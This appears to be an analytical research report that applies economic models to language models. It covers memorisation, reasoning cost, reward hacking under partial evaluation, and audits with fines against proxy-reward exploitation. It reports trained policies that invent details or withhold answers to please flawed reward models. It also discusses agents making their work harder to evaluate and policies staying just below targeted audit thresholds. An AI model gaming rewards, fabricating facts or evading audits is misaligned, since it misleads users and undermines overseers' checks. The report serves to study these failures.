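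They trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, in three settings. In the first, the network sees coloured balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. In the second, it sees inputs and noisy outputs from a linear rule and predicts the output for a new input. In the third, it sees noisy items with labels and must label an item it has just seen. For each setting, they drew D tasks, such as D different urns, from a known distribution and trained the network only on those.

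A network could predict well in two ways. A memorising predictor infers which of the D training tasks probably produced the prompt and predicts accordingly. A generalising predictor allows for every task that the original distribution could have produced. Both use Bayes' rule, but with different assumptions about which tasks are possible.

Suppose the training urns were 20% red and 80% red, and the network receives 100 balls from a new urn, 60 of them red. The memorising predictor assigns almost all its probability to the 80% urn, so it gives the next ball an 80% chance of being red. A generalising predictor that starts by treating every proportion as equally likely puts that chance at 61/102, or about 60%. The memorising predictor does better on the training urns but worse on new ones.

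The networks mostly behaved like one of these two predictors. They memorised with few tasks and generalised with many. With an intermediate number, they generalised at first and later switched to memorising, even though memorising had the lower training loss throughout.

Wurgaft and colleagues explained this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They assumed that networks favour simple solutions at first and that evidence for the better-fitting solution builds up more and more slowly during training. After N training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

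η = c · N^(1−a) · ΔL − ΔK.

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's training loss is. ΔK is the extra complexity of memorising, which equals log 2 · (K_M^b − K_G^b). The researchers estimated K_M and K_G by compressing the code and data each predictor needs and taking the smallest resulting size. The network's predicted output is an average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by these odds.

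The only free parameters are a, b and c, which the researchers fitted to networks' outputs for some combinations of N and D. The formula also closely predicted the outputs for combinations left out of the fitting. Over 72 sets of conditions, which varied network width, prompt length and task dimension, the average R² was 0.97 for linear regression. The average agreement was 0.92 for classification, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns. These averages include the fitted combinations, so they may overstate the accuracy on new ones, but a formula with only three parameters has little flexibility to fit so many outputs.

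The formula makes a further prediction about when a network will start to memorise. Setting η to zero gives the step at which the two predictors have equal weight:

N* = ( ΔK / (c · ΔL) )^(1/(1−a)).

If a is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so doubling the extra complexity of memorising quadruples the delay. More tasks also reduce the advantage of memorising, which lengthens the delay further. The delay should therefore grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks. It did in the urn experiments, although the last two observed points deviated from the predicted curve.

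Wider networks memorised more, as we would expect if extra capacity reduces the penalty on complex solutions. The formula matched this with a lower value of b, but the researchers had fitted b to the networks' behaviour, so the match is weaker evidence than the delay.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that loss and complexity do not fully explain whether a network memorises or generalises first. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from varying numbers of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The networks went straight to memorising when there were fewer than about 94 chains, but learned to generalise first when there were more. Slowing the learning of one part of the generalising mechanism roughly doubled this threshold, even though the data and architecture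 were the same.

This change left the loss and complexity of both solutions untouched, so it should have no effect in a model where the network ends up with the solution that better trades off loss against complexity. It does have an effect, because a solution that forms early can keep another from developing. Wurgaft and colleagues' parameters depend on how a network learns, so refitting them might account for the difference, but a forecaster could refit them only after observing the new behaviour.

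Chance also affects how soon a network generalises near the threshold. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains, with different random starting parameters. Some soon learned to generalise, while others still hadn't after 50,000 steps. A model based only on the data, the architecture and the length of training would make the same prediction for all of them.

Capacity probably sets a separate threshold at about 7,000 chains, above which Gibson and colleagues expect networks never to switch to memorising. No finite training run could confirm this, so they estimated the threshold from how quickly the delay before switching grew with the number of chains. In a simplified version of the memorising mechanism, removing one layer from the part that retrieves the stored chains cut the corresponding threshold by a factor of ten. The comparative static for capacity therefore looks sound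 in this setting, since a network that can store less stops memorising at a smaller number of tasks.

Such a forecast is much harder to make for a large language model. Wurgaft and colleagues knew the distribution of tasks, could write down both strategies in advance and could estimate how complex each one was. Nobody has a list of the possible strategies for a model trained on Internet text, and a strategy missing from the list can't appear in the forecast. Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on sequences from the training tasks and left extending it to unfamiliar tasks for later work, so even in the small settings we don't know how well it forecasts behaviour under distribution shift.

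### Computation at answering time

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and each additional token takes time and money. A model is resource-rational, in the sense used here, if it reasons only for as long as the benefit justifies that time and money. Resource rationality is easy to predict if the reward includes a penalty for tokens, as it did for De Sabbata and colleagues' models. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) claim in *Are More Tokens Rational?* that it emerges even without such a penalty.

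Their test is a logic puzzle. The model sees a table of trials, each listing the values of several on/off variables and an outcome. The outcome is a stated logical function of two of the variables, and the model has to find which two. The researchers generated 3,000 puzzles with 3 to 16 variables and gave them to two reasoning models (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-Next Thinking) and their ordinary counterparts (DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-Next Instruct).

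A solver can check each pair against every trial, or go through the trials and eliminate the pairs that each trial rules out. With 3 variables there are 3 pairs to check, but with 16 there are 120. The models mostly checked each pair when there were few variables, and switched to elimination as the number grew.

The exceptions were XOR, where the outcome is on if exactly one of the two variables is on, and its opposite, XNOR. The DeepSeek models moved towards elimination less on these puzzles than on others, and the Qwen models almost never used it. Hu and colleagues argue that elimination is inefficient on these puzzles because each trial rules out few pairs, so the solver must track a long list that shrinks slowly.

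A simple count doesn't support the claim that the list of possible pairs shrinks slowly for XOR. Suppose 8 of 16 variables are on in a trial, and all 120 pairs are still possible and equally likely. If the function is AND, 28 pairs remain when the outcome is on and 92 when it is off, so the expected number remaining is about 77. If the function is XOR, 64 pairs remain when the outcome is on and 56 when it is off, so the expected number is about 60. On average, the list shrinks faster for XOR.

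XOR may still make elimination harder in another way. When the outcome of an AND trial is on, the solver can cross out all 8 variables that were off. An XOR trial never rules out an individual variable, so the solver has to keep track of pairs. The claim that the models respond to the difficulty of elimination would then still hold, but this is a different kind of difficulty, which the experiment did not measure.

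The statistical support for the general claim is also modest. The best model of when elimination occurred used the number of pairs, the number of trials and their interaction, and had a pseudo-R² of 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The number of pairs alone gave 0.147. Another language model labelled the strategies and agreed with human labels on 86% of a sample of 100.

A greater difficulty is that a change of strategy doesn't show that the models were economising on tokens. Suppose that checking takes 10 tokens per pair, while elimination takes 200 tokens plus 2 per pair. Elimination then uses fewer tokens when there are more than 25 pairs, which happens with 8 or more variables. If both methods always find the answer, an optimality model with even a tiny penalty per token predicts a switch at 8 variables, while one with no penalty predicts no particular choice.

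We therefore want to know whether the models switched at about the point where elimination started to save tokens. Hu and colleagues report how the length of the reasoning grew with the size of the puzzle, but not how many tokens each strategy needed for puzzles of the same size. They also did not compare these models with models trained under an explicit penalty on tokens. Their results show that models adapt their reasoning to the problem, but not that they trade accuracy against the number of tokens they use.

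Accuracy or habit could explain the change equally well. A model rewarded only for correct answers might learn to avoid checking 120 pairs because it tends to make a mistake along the way. The ordinary models changed strategy too, so the explanation can't depend on reinforcement learning that only the reasoning models received. The models may have picked up the habit from worked solutions in their training data, written by people who had good reasons to save effort. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that longer reasoning might reflect limits on how well the network keeps track of intermediate results, rather than a deliberate allocation of resources.

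Other evidence suggests that models waste much of their computation. Oh and Gobet cite work by Luo and colleagues (2025) in which models that began with a poor approach rarely recovered through further reasoning, and their performance fell by nearly 20%. An agent that weighed the value of each additional step would often do better to start again. The K2 Team's terminal agent, which sent interrupt commands turn after turn, is a cruder example. Models may still adapt their computation to a task's difficulty, but these cases make it risky to assume that a long chain of reasoning was worth the computation.

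More computation also doesn't move every model towards the same behaviour. Murthy and colleagues compared models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no reasoning, a low reasoning budget and a medium one. By default, the reasoning models chose words that made them look more concerned with being informative, with no significant difference between the low and medium budgets. When the prompt told the models to make someone feel good, a low budget strengthened a pattern that Murthy and colleagues associate with flattery. The Google and OpenAI comparisons used different models with and without reasoning, so we can't attribute the whole change to the budget.

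A better test of resource rationality would vary the penalty for computation. Researchers could train copies of one model with different penalties per token, after measuring each strategy's accuracy and token use. If elimination used fewer tokens but was slightly less accurate on certain puzzles, the copies trained with larger penalties should use it more often on those puzzles. A copy trained without a penalty should choose the more accurate method, however many tokens it takes. If that copy chose elimination anyway, the result would be much better evidence for Hu and colleagues' claim, provided the researchers could rule out that the model already favoured elimination before this training.

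## When the evaluator measures only part of what matters

Evaluators, like agents, are limited. They usually measure only some of what their designers want, and an agent with limited effort will tend to put more of it into what the evaluator measures. Economists analysed this problem in employees long before AI developers encountered it with reward models.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

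*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to concentrate on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The supporters would be right if teachers chose only how hard to work, but teachers also choose how to divide their work among tasks.

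In a simple version of the model, an employee chooses how much effort to put into a measured task and an unmeasured one. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance. If the measurement is free of error, the best bonus rate is

α = B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ and C₂₂ are second derivatives of the employee's cost of effort. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the employee withdraws from the unmeasured task for each extra unit he puts into the measured one.

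Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If the tasks don't compete for effort, the ratio is 0 and the best bonus rate is 1, the full value of the extra work. If the employee takes half a unit of effort from the unmeasured task for each unit he adds to the measured one, the best rate is 0.5. If he takes a whole unit, the best rate is 0, because the bonus only moves effort from one task to an equally valuable one.

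Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for home renovation rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. They assume that a contractor will work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how he divides them between speed and care, so he follows the homeowner's wishes. With even a small bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed earns him more than an hour spent on careful work, so he stops taking care. If a careless job is worthless to the homeowner, the best contract has no bonus. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily, and their contracts often reward punctuality.

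Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite studies of electronics firms, some of which employed their own salespeople while others used independent representatives. The best predictor of employing salespeople was how hard it was to measure what each one sold. This fits the theory, in which incentives should be weak where measurement is poor. But Holmstrom and Milgrom built the model to explain such puzzles, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

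Developers can't copy the fixed fee exactly, because a model learns nothing from reinforcement learning without a reward. But they can weaken the incentive, for instance with a larger penalty for departing from the starting model. They could also follow Holmstrom and Milgrom's recommendation to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

### The same model for an AI agent

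Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of an agent's work has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers only K of these N dimensions, with K smaller than N.
3. The agent's effort responds positively to the evaluation.
4. The agent's effort is limited.
5. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does some fixed share of the pairs of tools, because one tool's output may be the wrong input for another.

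Let w_i be the value of quality i to the designers, and g_i(e_i) the amount of it that effort e_i produces, with diminishing returns. The agent behaves as if it were maximising

Σ v_i · g_i(e_i), with Σ e_i ≤ B,

where B is its total effort. The effective weights v_i are

v_i = λ · r_i + (1 − λ) · w_i if the evaluator measures quality i,

v_i = (1 − λ) · w_i if it doesn't.

Here r_i is the evaluator's weight on the quality. The alignment gap, λ, lies between 0 and 1 and gives the extent to which the agent's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the designers' goals. At the best split, every quality that gets some effort satisfies

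v_i · g_i′(e_i) = μ,

where μ is the shadow price of effort.

Suppose the designers give two qualities a weight of 1 each, and effort e on either quality returns √e. The evaluator measures only the first and gives it the correct weight of 1. With an alignment gap of 0.5, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. This is the same ratio as in the effort example at the start of the report, so an agent with ten units of effort again splits them 8 and 2. The designers would prefer 5 and 5, and the agent's split gives them about 5% less than the attainable value.

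Wang and Huang prove that if every quality gets some effort, each unmeasured quality gets less than the designers would choose. Unmeasured qualities have the lowest ratio of effective weight to true weight, so effort shifts from them to the measured ones. The result is sound given the model.

They call this ratio, D_i = v_i / w_i, the distortion index. An employer can rarely observe how a performance measure responds to each kind of effort, but developers can estimate r_i by differentiating the reward model. If they can also estimate λ and their own weights, they could calculate the index before releasing the agent.

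A quality gets too much effort if its index is above a threshold, and too little if it is below. The threshold is the shadow price of effort at the agent's split divided by the shadow price at the designers' split. With the original weights this is 0.177/0.224, or about 0.79, which lies between the two qualities' indices. Wang and Huang claim that the threshold for a measured quality is 1, but in our example the measured quality has an index of exactly 1 and gets 8 units instead of 5. If the evaluator gave it a weight of only 0.8, its index would be 0.9 and it would still get 7.6 units.

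### Whether more tools make the problem worse

The paper's most alarming claim is that the severity of reward hacking increases "without bound" as agents get more tools. The first step of the argument is plausible. Ten tools can form 45 pairs and 100 tools can form 4,950, so a developer who can add only a fixed number of checks per new tool will cover a shrinking share of the qualities that matter. Wang and Huang show that this share approaches zero unless evaluation resources grow at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

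They then assume that distortion rises whenever coverage falls, citing their main theorem, which shows only that some distortion exists. They don't define severity separately, and the distortion index of an unmeasured quality stays at 1 − λ no matter how many tools there are. They do define a loss, the value of the designers' best split minus the value of the agent's split, so we can check whether this loss grows.

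We can keep the ten units of effort, the square-root returns and the single measured quality, and add more unmeasured qualities that are each worth 1. The loss, as a share of the best attainable value, is then:

| Number of qualities, one measured | Loss with an alignment gap of 0.5 | Loss with an alignment gap of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.1% | 25.8% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 54.7% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 46.7% |

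With a gap of 0.5, the relative loss shrinks as coverage falls, while the absolute loss rises from 0.23 to 0.35 and then drops to 0.15. When there are 100 qualities, the agent gives the measured one 0.39 units instead of 0.1, but it neglects each of the other 99 only very slightly, giving them 0.097 units each instead of 0.1.

The claim is better supported if the agent responds to almost nothing but its score. With a gap of 0.95, the loss more than doubles from 2 qualities to 10, although it is lower again at 100. The claim is also better supported if the number of measured qualities grows with the number of tools. If the gap is 0.5, the evaluator measures one quality per tool and every pair of tools adds an unmeasured one, the loss is 3.8% with 2 tools, 5.7% with 5 and 0.9% with 100. In absolute terms, the loss keeps rising but levels off at about 2.2. So more tools can make matters worse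 over some range, but falling coverage alone doesn't make the loss grow without bound.

This arithmetic also assumes that the value of the work is a simple sum, so that plenty of one quality makes up for a shortage of another. If one unmeasured quality is essential, as care was in the renovation example, neglecting it could cause a far larger loss. How much an agent loses by neglecting the unmeasured qualities therefore depends on what they are, and their number is a poor guide to it.

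Measuring more qualities can increase the loss. With ten qualities and a gap of 0.5, an agent splits its effort evenly when the evaluator measures nothing, and there is no loss. The loss is 3.5% if the evaluator measures one quality, 5.7% if it measures three and 1.2% if it measures nine. Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed fee works for the same reason. This comparison depends on the agent putting in full effort in the right proportions when nobody measures anything, which is a strong assumption for a model before reinforcement learning. Still, it is a reason to doubt the general advice to expand coverage.

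Whether one overall score for the whole task avoids this problem depends on how much weight the score gives to each quality. The sum of two qualities, for example, is a single number, and an agent that maximises it will split its effort 5 and 5. Wang and Huang argue that a single number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, so nearly everything remains unmeasured, but this confuses the number of scores with the number of qualities that affect them. A real reward model probably gets some of the weights wrong, but we have to examine it to know which.

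Wang and Huang also propose a test, which they haven't run, of whether giving the same model more tools makes it do worse on qualities that nobody evaluates. A decline alone wouldn't support their account, because even a perfectly aligned agent would have to spread a fixed amount of effort over more qualities. The experimenter would have to show that the unmeasured qualities declined more than the measured ones.

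*reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library, based on the theory, that checks how well a reward model distinguishes good from bad responses on each quality and flags the qualities the model covers worst. For an agent with T tools, the library multiplies each quality's distortion score by log₂(2^T/(T + 1) + 1) and caps the result at 1. With ten tools the multiplier is about 6.6, so all qualities with scores above about 0.15 end up at 1 and can no longer be ranked against each other. The multiplier is a heuristic that doesn't follow from Wang and Huang's model, so developers would do better to rely on the original scores.

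### The assumption that does the work

Wang and Huang say that no alignment researcher should reject their axioms, because denying that effort responds to evaluation means denying that alignment training can work at all.

However, a sceptic can agree that training changes behaviour and still doubt that a trained policy divides its effort as if it were maximising a weighted sum, since a policy made of habits also changes when its training changes. The prediction of 8 and 2 requires the stronger claim about maximisation, which Wang and Huang introduce separately as a "behavioral regularity assumption" and defend with Friedman's as-if argument. So the third axiom either is too weak to yield the prediction or already includes the claim the sceptic doubts.

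The alignment gap makes the model hard to refute. In the example with two qualities, a gap near 0 gives a split of about 5 and 5, a gap near 1 gives about 10 and 0, and values in between give the splits in between. Wang and Huang suggest estimating the gap by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. This is sensible, but we have to estimate the gap on one set of tasks and predict behaviour on another. Otherwise we have the same problem as when we choose a discount rate to fit a foraging agent's overstay.

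Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will spend some effort on making its work harder to evaluate. Suppose that each unit of effort spent this way adds 0.1 to the agent's objective. With ten units of effort, an extra unit of ordinary work adds about 0.18, so the agent has no reason to make evaluation harder. Ordinary work has diminishing returns, so with 40 units an extra unit adds only about 0.09. Making evaluation harder becomes worthwhile at about 31 units. The example relies on this effort having constant returns, and Wang and Huang acknowledge that they haven't proved the conjecture in general.

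### An experiment with two flawed reward models

The theory predicts that policies will produce whatever the evaluator rewards, whether or not it is valuable. Wang and colleagues (a different Wang) tested this in the experiments where policies learned to invent details. They treat a policy as a firm and its reward model as a regulator, and call any proxy reward without a corresponding gold reward "rent".

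They averaged two large reward models to make a gold reward, and used it to rank pairs of responses. On these pairs they trained two smaller proxy reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, both open models. They gave the Qwen proxy less data so that both proxies picked the better response about 80% of the time. They then trained a Qwen policy and a Llama policy against each proxy for 600 steps, with three runs per combination.

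To measure rent, they put the proxy and gold rewards on a common scale and calculated

1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward).

Wang and colleagues define the capture index as the share of the gain in the proxy reward that isn't matched by a gain in the gold reward. If the proxy reward rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, the index is 40%. By the end of training, it was between 41% and 66%. The gold reward stopped improving but didn't fall much, which they attribute to the penalty for departing from the starting model.

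They also asked each policy about 300 things that don't exist, such as invented laws and towns, and asked it 300 ordinary factual questions. The results differed sharply between the two proxies:

| Policy and proxy | Proxy gain not backed by gold reward | Invented details about nonexistent things | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy before reinforcement learning | – | 83% | 10% |
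| Qwen policy, Qwen proxy | 41% | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen policy, Llama proxy | 43% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama policy before reinforcement learning | – | 95% | 21% |
| Llama policy, Qwen proxy | 61% | 100% | 10% |
| Llama policy, Llama proxy | 66% | 30% | 98% |

Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy scored answers higher when they confidently stated specific details, and the policies trained on it kept inventing such details. The Llama proxy scored answers higher when they looked diligent, and the policies trained on it typically explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one.

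The fabrication rates of 97% and 100% overstate the effect of reinforcement learning, because both policies already fabricated most of the time before it. Training on the Llama proxy caused a much larger change. The Llama policy trained on this proxy answered 2% of the ordinary questions correctly, down from 35%, so it had mostly learned not to answer. The change looks like an improvement if we consider only the questions about nonexistent things.

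Wang and colleagues conclude that rent follows the extra reward the proxy gives for a particular behaviour. For the Qwen proxy, they could have forecast the direction before reinforcement learning, because the proxy already scored invented details higher than honest uncertainty, by 0.46 standard deviations for one policy and 0.73 for the other.

The Llama proxy is a harder case. Before reinforcement learning, it gave the Qwen policy's fabrications no scoring advantage over honest uncertainty, but gave the Llama policy's fabrications an advantage of 0.56. From these scores alone, a forecaster would have expected the Qwen policy to change little and the Llama policy to fabricate more, yet both came to fabricate far less. In the Qwen policy's later answers, the proxy scored fabrications lower than honest uncertainty. So a scoring advantage measured on a starting model's responses may not last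 once the policy starts to write different ones, and a forecaster has to consider the alternatives the policy may discover.

By contrast, sycophancy (here, adopting a wrong answer suggested by the user) didn't grow during training. It lowered the gold reward by 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations but made little difference to the proxy reward. The increase in wrong answers caused by a user's suggestion stayed within 9 percentage points of its starting level for every combination of policy and proxy, although the Llama policy under the Llama proxy committed to so few answers that its figure is very uncertain. When a fault doesn't affect the proxy reward, training on that reward creates no pressure to reduce or increase the fault. Sycophancy might well grow under a proxy that rewards agreement.

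The pattern fits the idea that effort goes where the reward is, but limited effort probably isn't the whole explanation. In Wang and Huang's model, the agent neglects one quality because it needs the effort for another. These policies weren't held to a fixed length, and their average responses grew under every combination, in one case from 218 to 847 tokens. The Llama proxy's policies had room for both an answer and advice on finding one. They probably left the answer out because the proxy scored responses higher without it, in which case the evaluator would be penalising a quality that matters instead of ignoring it.

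Wang and colleagues also rescored the responses after removing particular features. Formatting accounted for 35% of the rent when the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy, but at most 4% under the Llama proxy, where lists of outside resources mattered slightly more. To make a useful forecast of how policies will exploit a reward model, we therefore need to know which features that model favours.

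A better evaluator reduced the unbacked share of the gain. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues used proxies trained on different amounts of data to choose the best of 64 responses. The unbacked share averaged 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs and 17% for those trained on 80,000. Occasional checks against the gold reward during reinforcement learning also lowered the share.

The policies and proxies had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and each combination had only three runs. Reinforcement learning used one proxy from each family, so the preference for confident specifics may be particular to that one reward model rather than common to Qwen models. The gold reward is itself a pair of models, so some of the apparent rent could come from their mistakes. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain all of it, because language models from another family agreed with the gold reward on about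 86% of test pairs.

### Effort when agents share the result

An evaluator may measure a team's output well and still not know who contributed what, a problem Holmstrom analysed in 1982. If an agent bears the whole burden of its effort but gets only a share of what the team gains, it may hold back even when the team's gain would outweigh the burden.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned this into a text game for two agents. Each agent chooses among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by paying for a query, and it can then post a warning. An agent that queries also gives up an easy question that would have earned it 0.35.

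In one version of the game, a script played the partner and always cooperated. The team's success was worth 1 in total, and the language model got a stated share of it. If a query costs k, the model gains from querying only when

share > 0.35 + k.

When k is 0.10, a model with a 50% share should query, but a model with a 40% share should not, even though its query would still bring the team 1 at a total cost of 0.45.

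Three models switched close to the predicted share. Across nine query costs, the average error was 0.013 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Sol never queried when doing so would lose 0.05 and always queried when it would gain 0.05.

The small error for Opus is misleading, however. Opus queried in 14.8% of the decisions where it would lose 0.05, but in 46.3% of all losing decisions, so it must have queried more often when it stood to lose more. Anthropic's Fable 5 queried in 97.9% of losing decisions. Both models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so they didn't simply misunderstand the payoffs. Their written explanations sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritised keeping the other agent safe. If we assume a model maximises its own stated payoff, we will predict Sol well and Fable very badly.

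The experimenters told the models about the payoffs but didn't use them to update the models' parameters, so the results don't show what training on such payoffs would do. The test measures whether a model adopts an objective it is given, not whether it maximises the reward used to train it.

The models also behaved differently when both players were language models. Under the standard payoffs, when a query costs less than 0.30, two agents do better if both query than if both answer the easy question. But once the cost is above 0.15, each agent would do better still by letting its partner query alone, so selfish agents should stop querying at 0.15. At a cost of 0.25, Sol still queried 80% of the time, Opus 56%, and Fable 1%. Fable had almost always accepted a loss to help a scripted partner, so we couldn't have inferred its behaviour here from that experiment.

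Malenfant then used an automatic method to rewrite the models' prompts for a higher game score. The score rewarded success, gave no credit for finding out which option was unsafe, and deducted points for queries. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22% to 100% while querying fell from 51% to almost nothing. In the games used to rewrite the prompts, the unsafe option always had the highest stated value, so the new prompts told the model to take the second-highest. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant made the unsafe option unrelated to the stated values, and to zero when the lowest-valued option was unsafe.

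A second method gave credit for a query only if it led to a better result than not querying, across games that looked identical but had different unsafe options. With the prompts this method produced, Muse and Opus queried every time and succeeded in all three versions of the game. But Opus also queried every time in the version where the lowest-valued option was unsafe, where it would have done at least as well without querying.

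## Audits and penalties

Developers who can't measure everything an agent does may still be able to check some of its work carefully. They can audit the work with some probability, use a more trusted score to replace or correct the ordinary one, and add a penalty for whatever the audit reveals. Economists have a simple model of how people respond to audits and penalties, and researchers have now tried it on trained policies.

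### Becker's condition

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* treats obedience to the law as something that has to be paid for. Let G be the gain from an offence, p the probability of detection and F the penalty. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about average outcomes, commits the offence if

G > p · F.

Raising either the probability or the severity of punishment can therefore make a profitable offence unprofitable, according to FindLaw's summary of the model. Deterrence depends only on the product of the two. A 2% chance of a fine of 50 and a 20% chance of a fine of 5 both cost the offender 1 on average, so either policy should deter an offence worth 0.8 but not one worth 1.2.

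The two policies are no longer equivalent if the agent cares about risk. The rare, heavy fine has the same average but a wider spread, so it should deter a risk-averse agent more and a risk-loving agent less.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) applies the condition to people who want an algorithm to accept them, such as loan applicants. In its example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, inflate his income at 0.3 or misreport his assets at 0.2. Getting caught faking costs him a further 2. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, misreporting assets has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, the lowest of the three, so he misreports them. If the lender detects 40%, misreporting assets costs 1.0 and inflating income costs 1.1, so he earns the credential.

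If the lender raises the detection rate to 40% for assets but leaves it at 5% for income, the applicant switches to inflating income, which costs 0.4. Predicting what an audit will deter therefore requires a complete list of the ways to cheat.

Checks are expensive and large fines often aren't, so very rare audits with enormous penalties seem to meet the condition at the lowest cost. However, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out that audits sometimes accuse honest people. A lender that doesn't bear this harm prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts it prefers milder penalties and more checks. The applicants in their analysis also know the detection rate before they act, whereas a policy in training usually has to learn about audits from their consequences.

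### Equal expected fines in training

Wang and colleagues tested Becker's prediction on the Qwen policy and Qwen proxy from their experiments on rent, the proxy reward not matched by gold reward. Unaudited responses got their proxy reward, while audited responses got their gold reward minus a fine of F times any rent above a tolerance. They set the tolerance so that 10% of the starting model's responses exceeded it. They paired audit rates (p) of 2%, 5% and 20% with F values of 50, 20 and 5 respectively, so p · F was always 1, and did three training runs of 600 steps for each pair.

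Audits fed the gold reward into training, so it was no longer a neutral measure of quality. Wang and colleagues instead had two judge models compare each final policy's responses with the starting model's on 300 prompts, and recorded how often the final policy won. They decided in advance that a win rate that rose with the audit rate, with a 95% interval for the slope that excluded zero, would support the view that certainty deters better than severity. An interval entirely within 0.03 of zero would be consistent with Becker.

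The win rate rose by 0.039 (interval 0.016 to 0.065) for each tenfold increase in the audit rate, so the rule favoured more certain audits.

| Condition | Share audited | Fine | Win rate | Proxy gain not backed by gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | – | 0.666 | 41% |
| Rare, severe | 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 20% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 21% |
| Frequent, mild | 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 11% |
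| Audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 0.680 | 37% |
| Audits above a threshold | 8.2% | 20 | 0.731 | 5% |
| Gold reward for every response | 100% | 0 | 0.757 | −26% |

The judges rated responses under rare, severe audits barely better than those under no audits, but these audits halved the unbacked share of the gain, as did the 5% audits. The unbacked share is arguably the more direct test of deterrence because the fines applied to rent. By this measure, Becker's prediction holds between audit rates of 2% and 5% but not at 20%. Less rent also doesn't guarantee better responses. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the policy with the lower score of two proxies, without audits, the unbacked share fell to 22%, but the win rate also fell, to 0.614.

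The three policies weren't quite equivalent even for a calculating agent. Suppose a response already exceeds the tolerance and the policy adds one more unit of rent. It gains 1 if no audit comes, and pays F if one does, so the expected change is

(1 − p) − p · F = −p,

since p · F is 1. The extra rent loses 0.02 on average with 2% audits and 0.20 with 20% audits. The expected fine is the same, but frequent audits also confiscate the rent itself more often.

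Wang and colleagues ran audits without fines to check how much of the improvement came from the gold rewards that audits introduce. At an audit rate of 5%, audits alone raised the win rate by only 0.014 and the fine added another 0.029, so the fine seems to account for most of the gain at that rate. They ran no such control at 20%, where audits replace four times as many rewards. Still, most of the improvement came between 2% and 5%, where the share of gold reward hardly changes, so gold reward is unlikely to explain all of the improvement as the audit rate rises.

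### How rare fines disrupt learning

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the result to the variance of the training signal. With an expected fine of 1 and an audit rate of p, the variance is (1 − p)/p for each unit of rent above the tolerance, which is 49 at a 2% audit rate and 4 at 20%.

Each training step used 512 responses. At the start, one response in ten exceeded the tolerance, and at that rate 2% audits fine an average of one response per step and 20% audits fine ten. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of the seven other responses to the same prompt from each response's reward. The difference, called the advantage, determines how strongly the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of that response. The most extreme negative advantage was −1.3 without audits, −7.5 with 20% audits and −28.7 with 2% audits.

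Suppose all eight responses to a prompt would score 0, but an audit fines one of them 21 points. Its advantage is −21, and each of the others gets an advantage of 3. The update therefore makes the other seven more likely, although they may contain just as much rent and simply not have been audited. These accidents average out over enough updates, but they may not if the policy takes large steps on small samples.

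If variance is the cause, larger batches or smaller steps should narrow the gap between rare and frequent audits at the same expected fine. Variance would explain the gap without assuming that the policy likes risk. Wang and colleagues didn't test this prediction, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

People also seem to respond better to frequent, mild enforcement, but probably for a different reason. According to an account by the American Technion Society, people faced with a temptation recall a few past experiences, and a rare heavy fine is seldom among them. Someone who recalls five occasions has a 90% chance of recalling no inspection if inspections happen 2% of the time, and a 33% chance if they happen 20% of the time. Such a person underweights the rare fine, whereas in training the fine has an enormous effect, but only on the few updates where it occurs. In either case,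 behaviour can differ from what we would predict for an agent that simply multiplied p by F.

### Audits that a policy can anticipate

Wang and colleagues also tried a targeted audit, which checked a response whenever the Qwen proxy scored it higher than the Llama proxy did by more than a fixed threshold. They set the threshold to catch 5% of the starting model's responses. A policy that could control this gap precisely would keep it just below the threshold and avoid every penalty. Tax economists look for the same behaviour in taxpayers, whose reported incomes often bunch just below the point where a higher rate or a stricter inspection begins.

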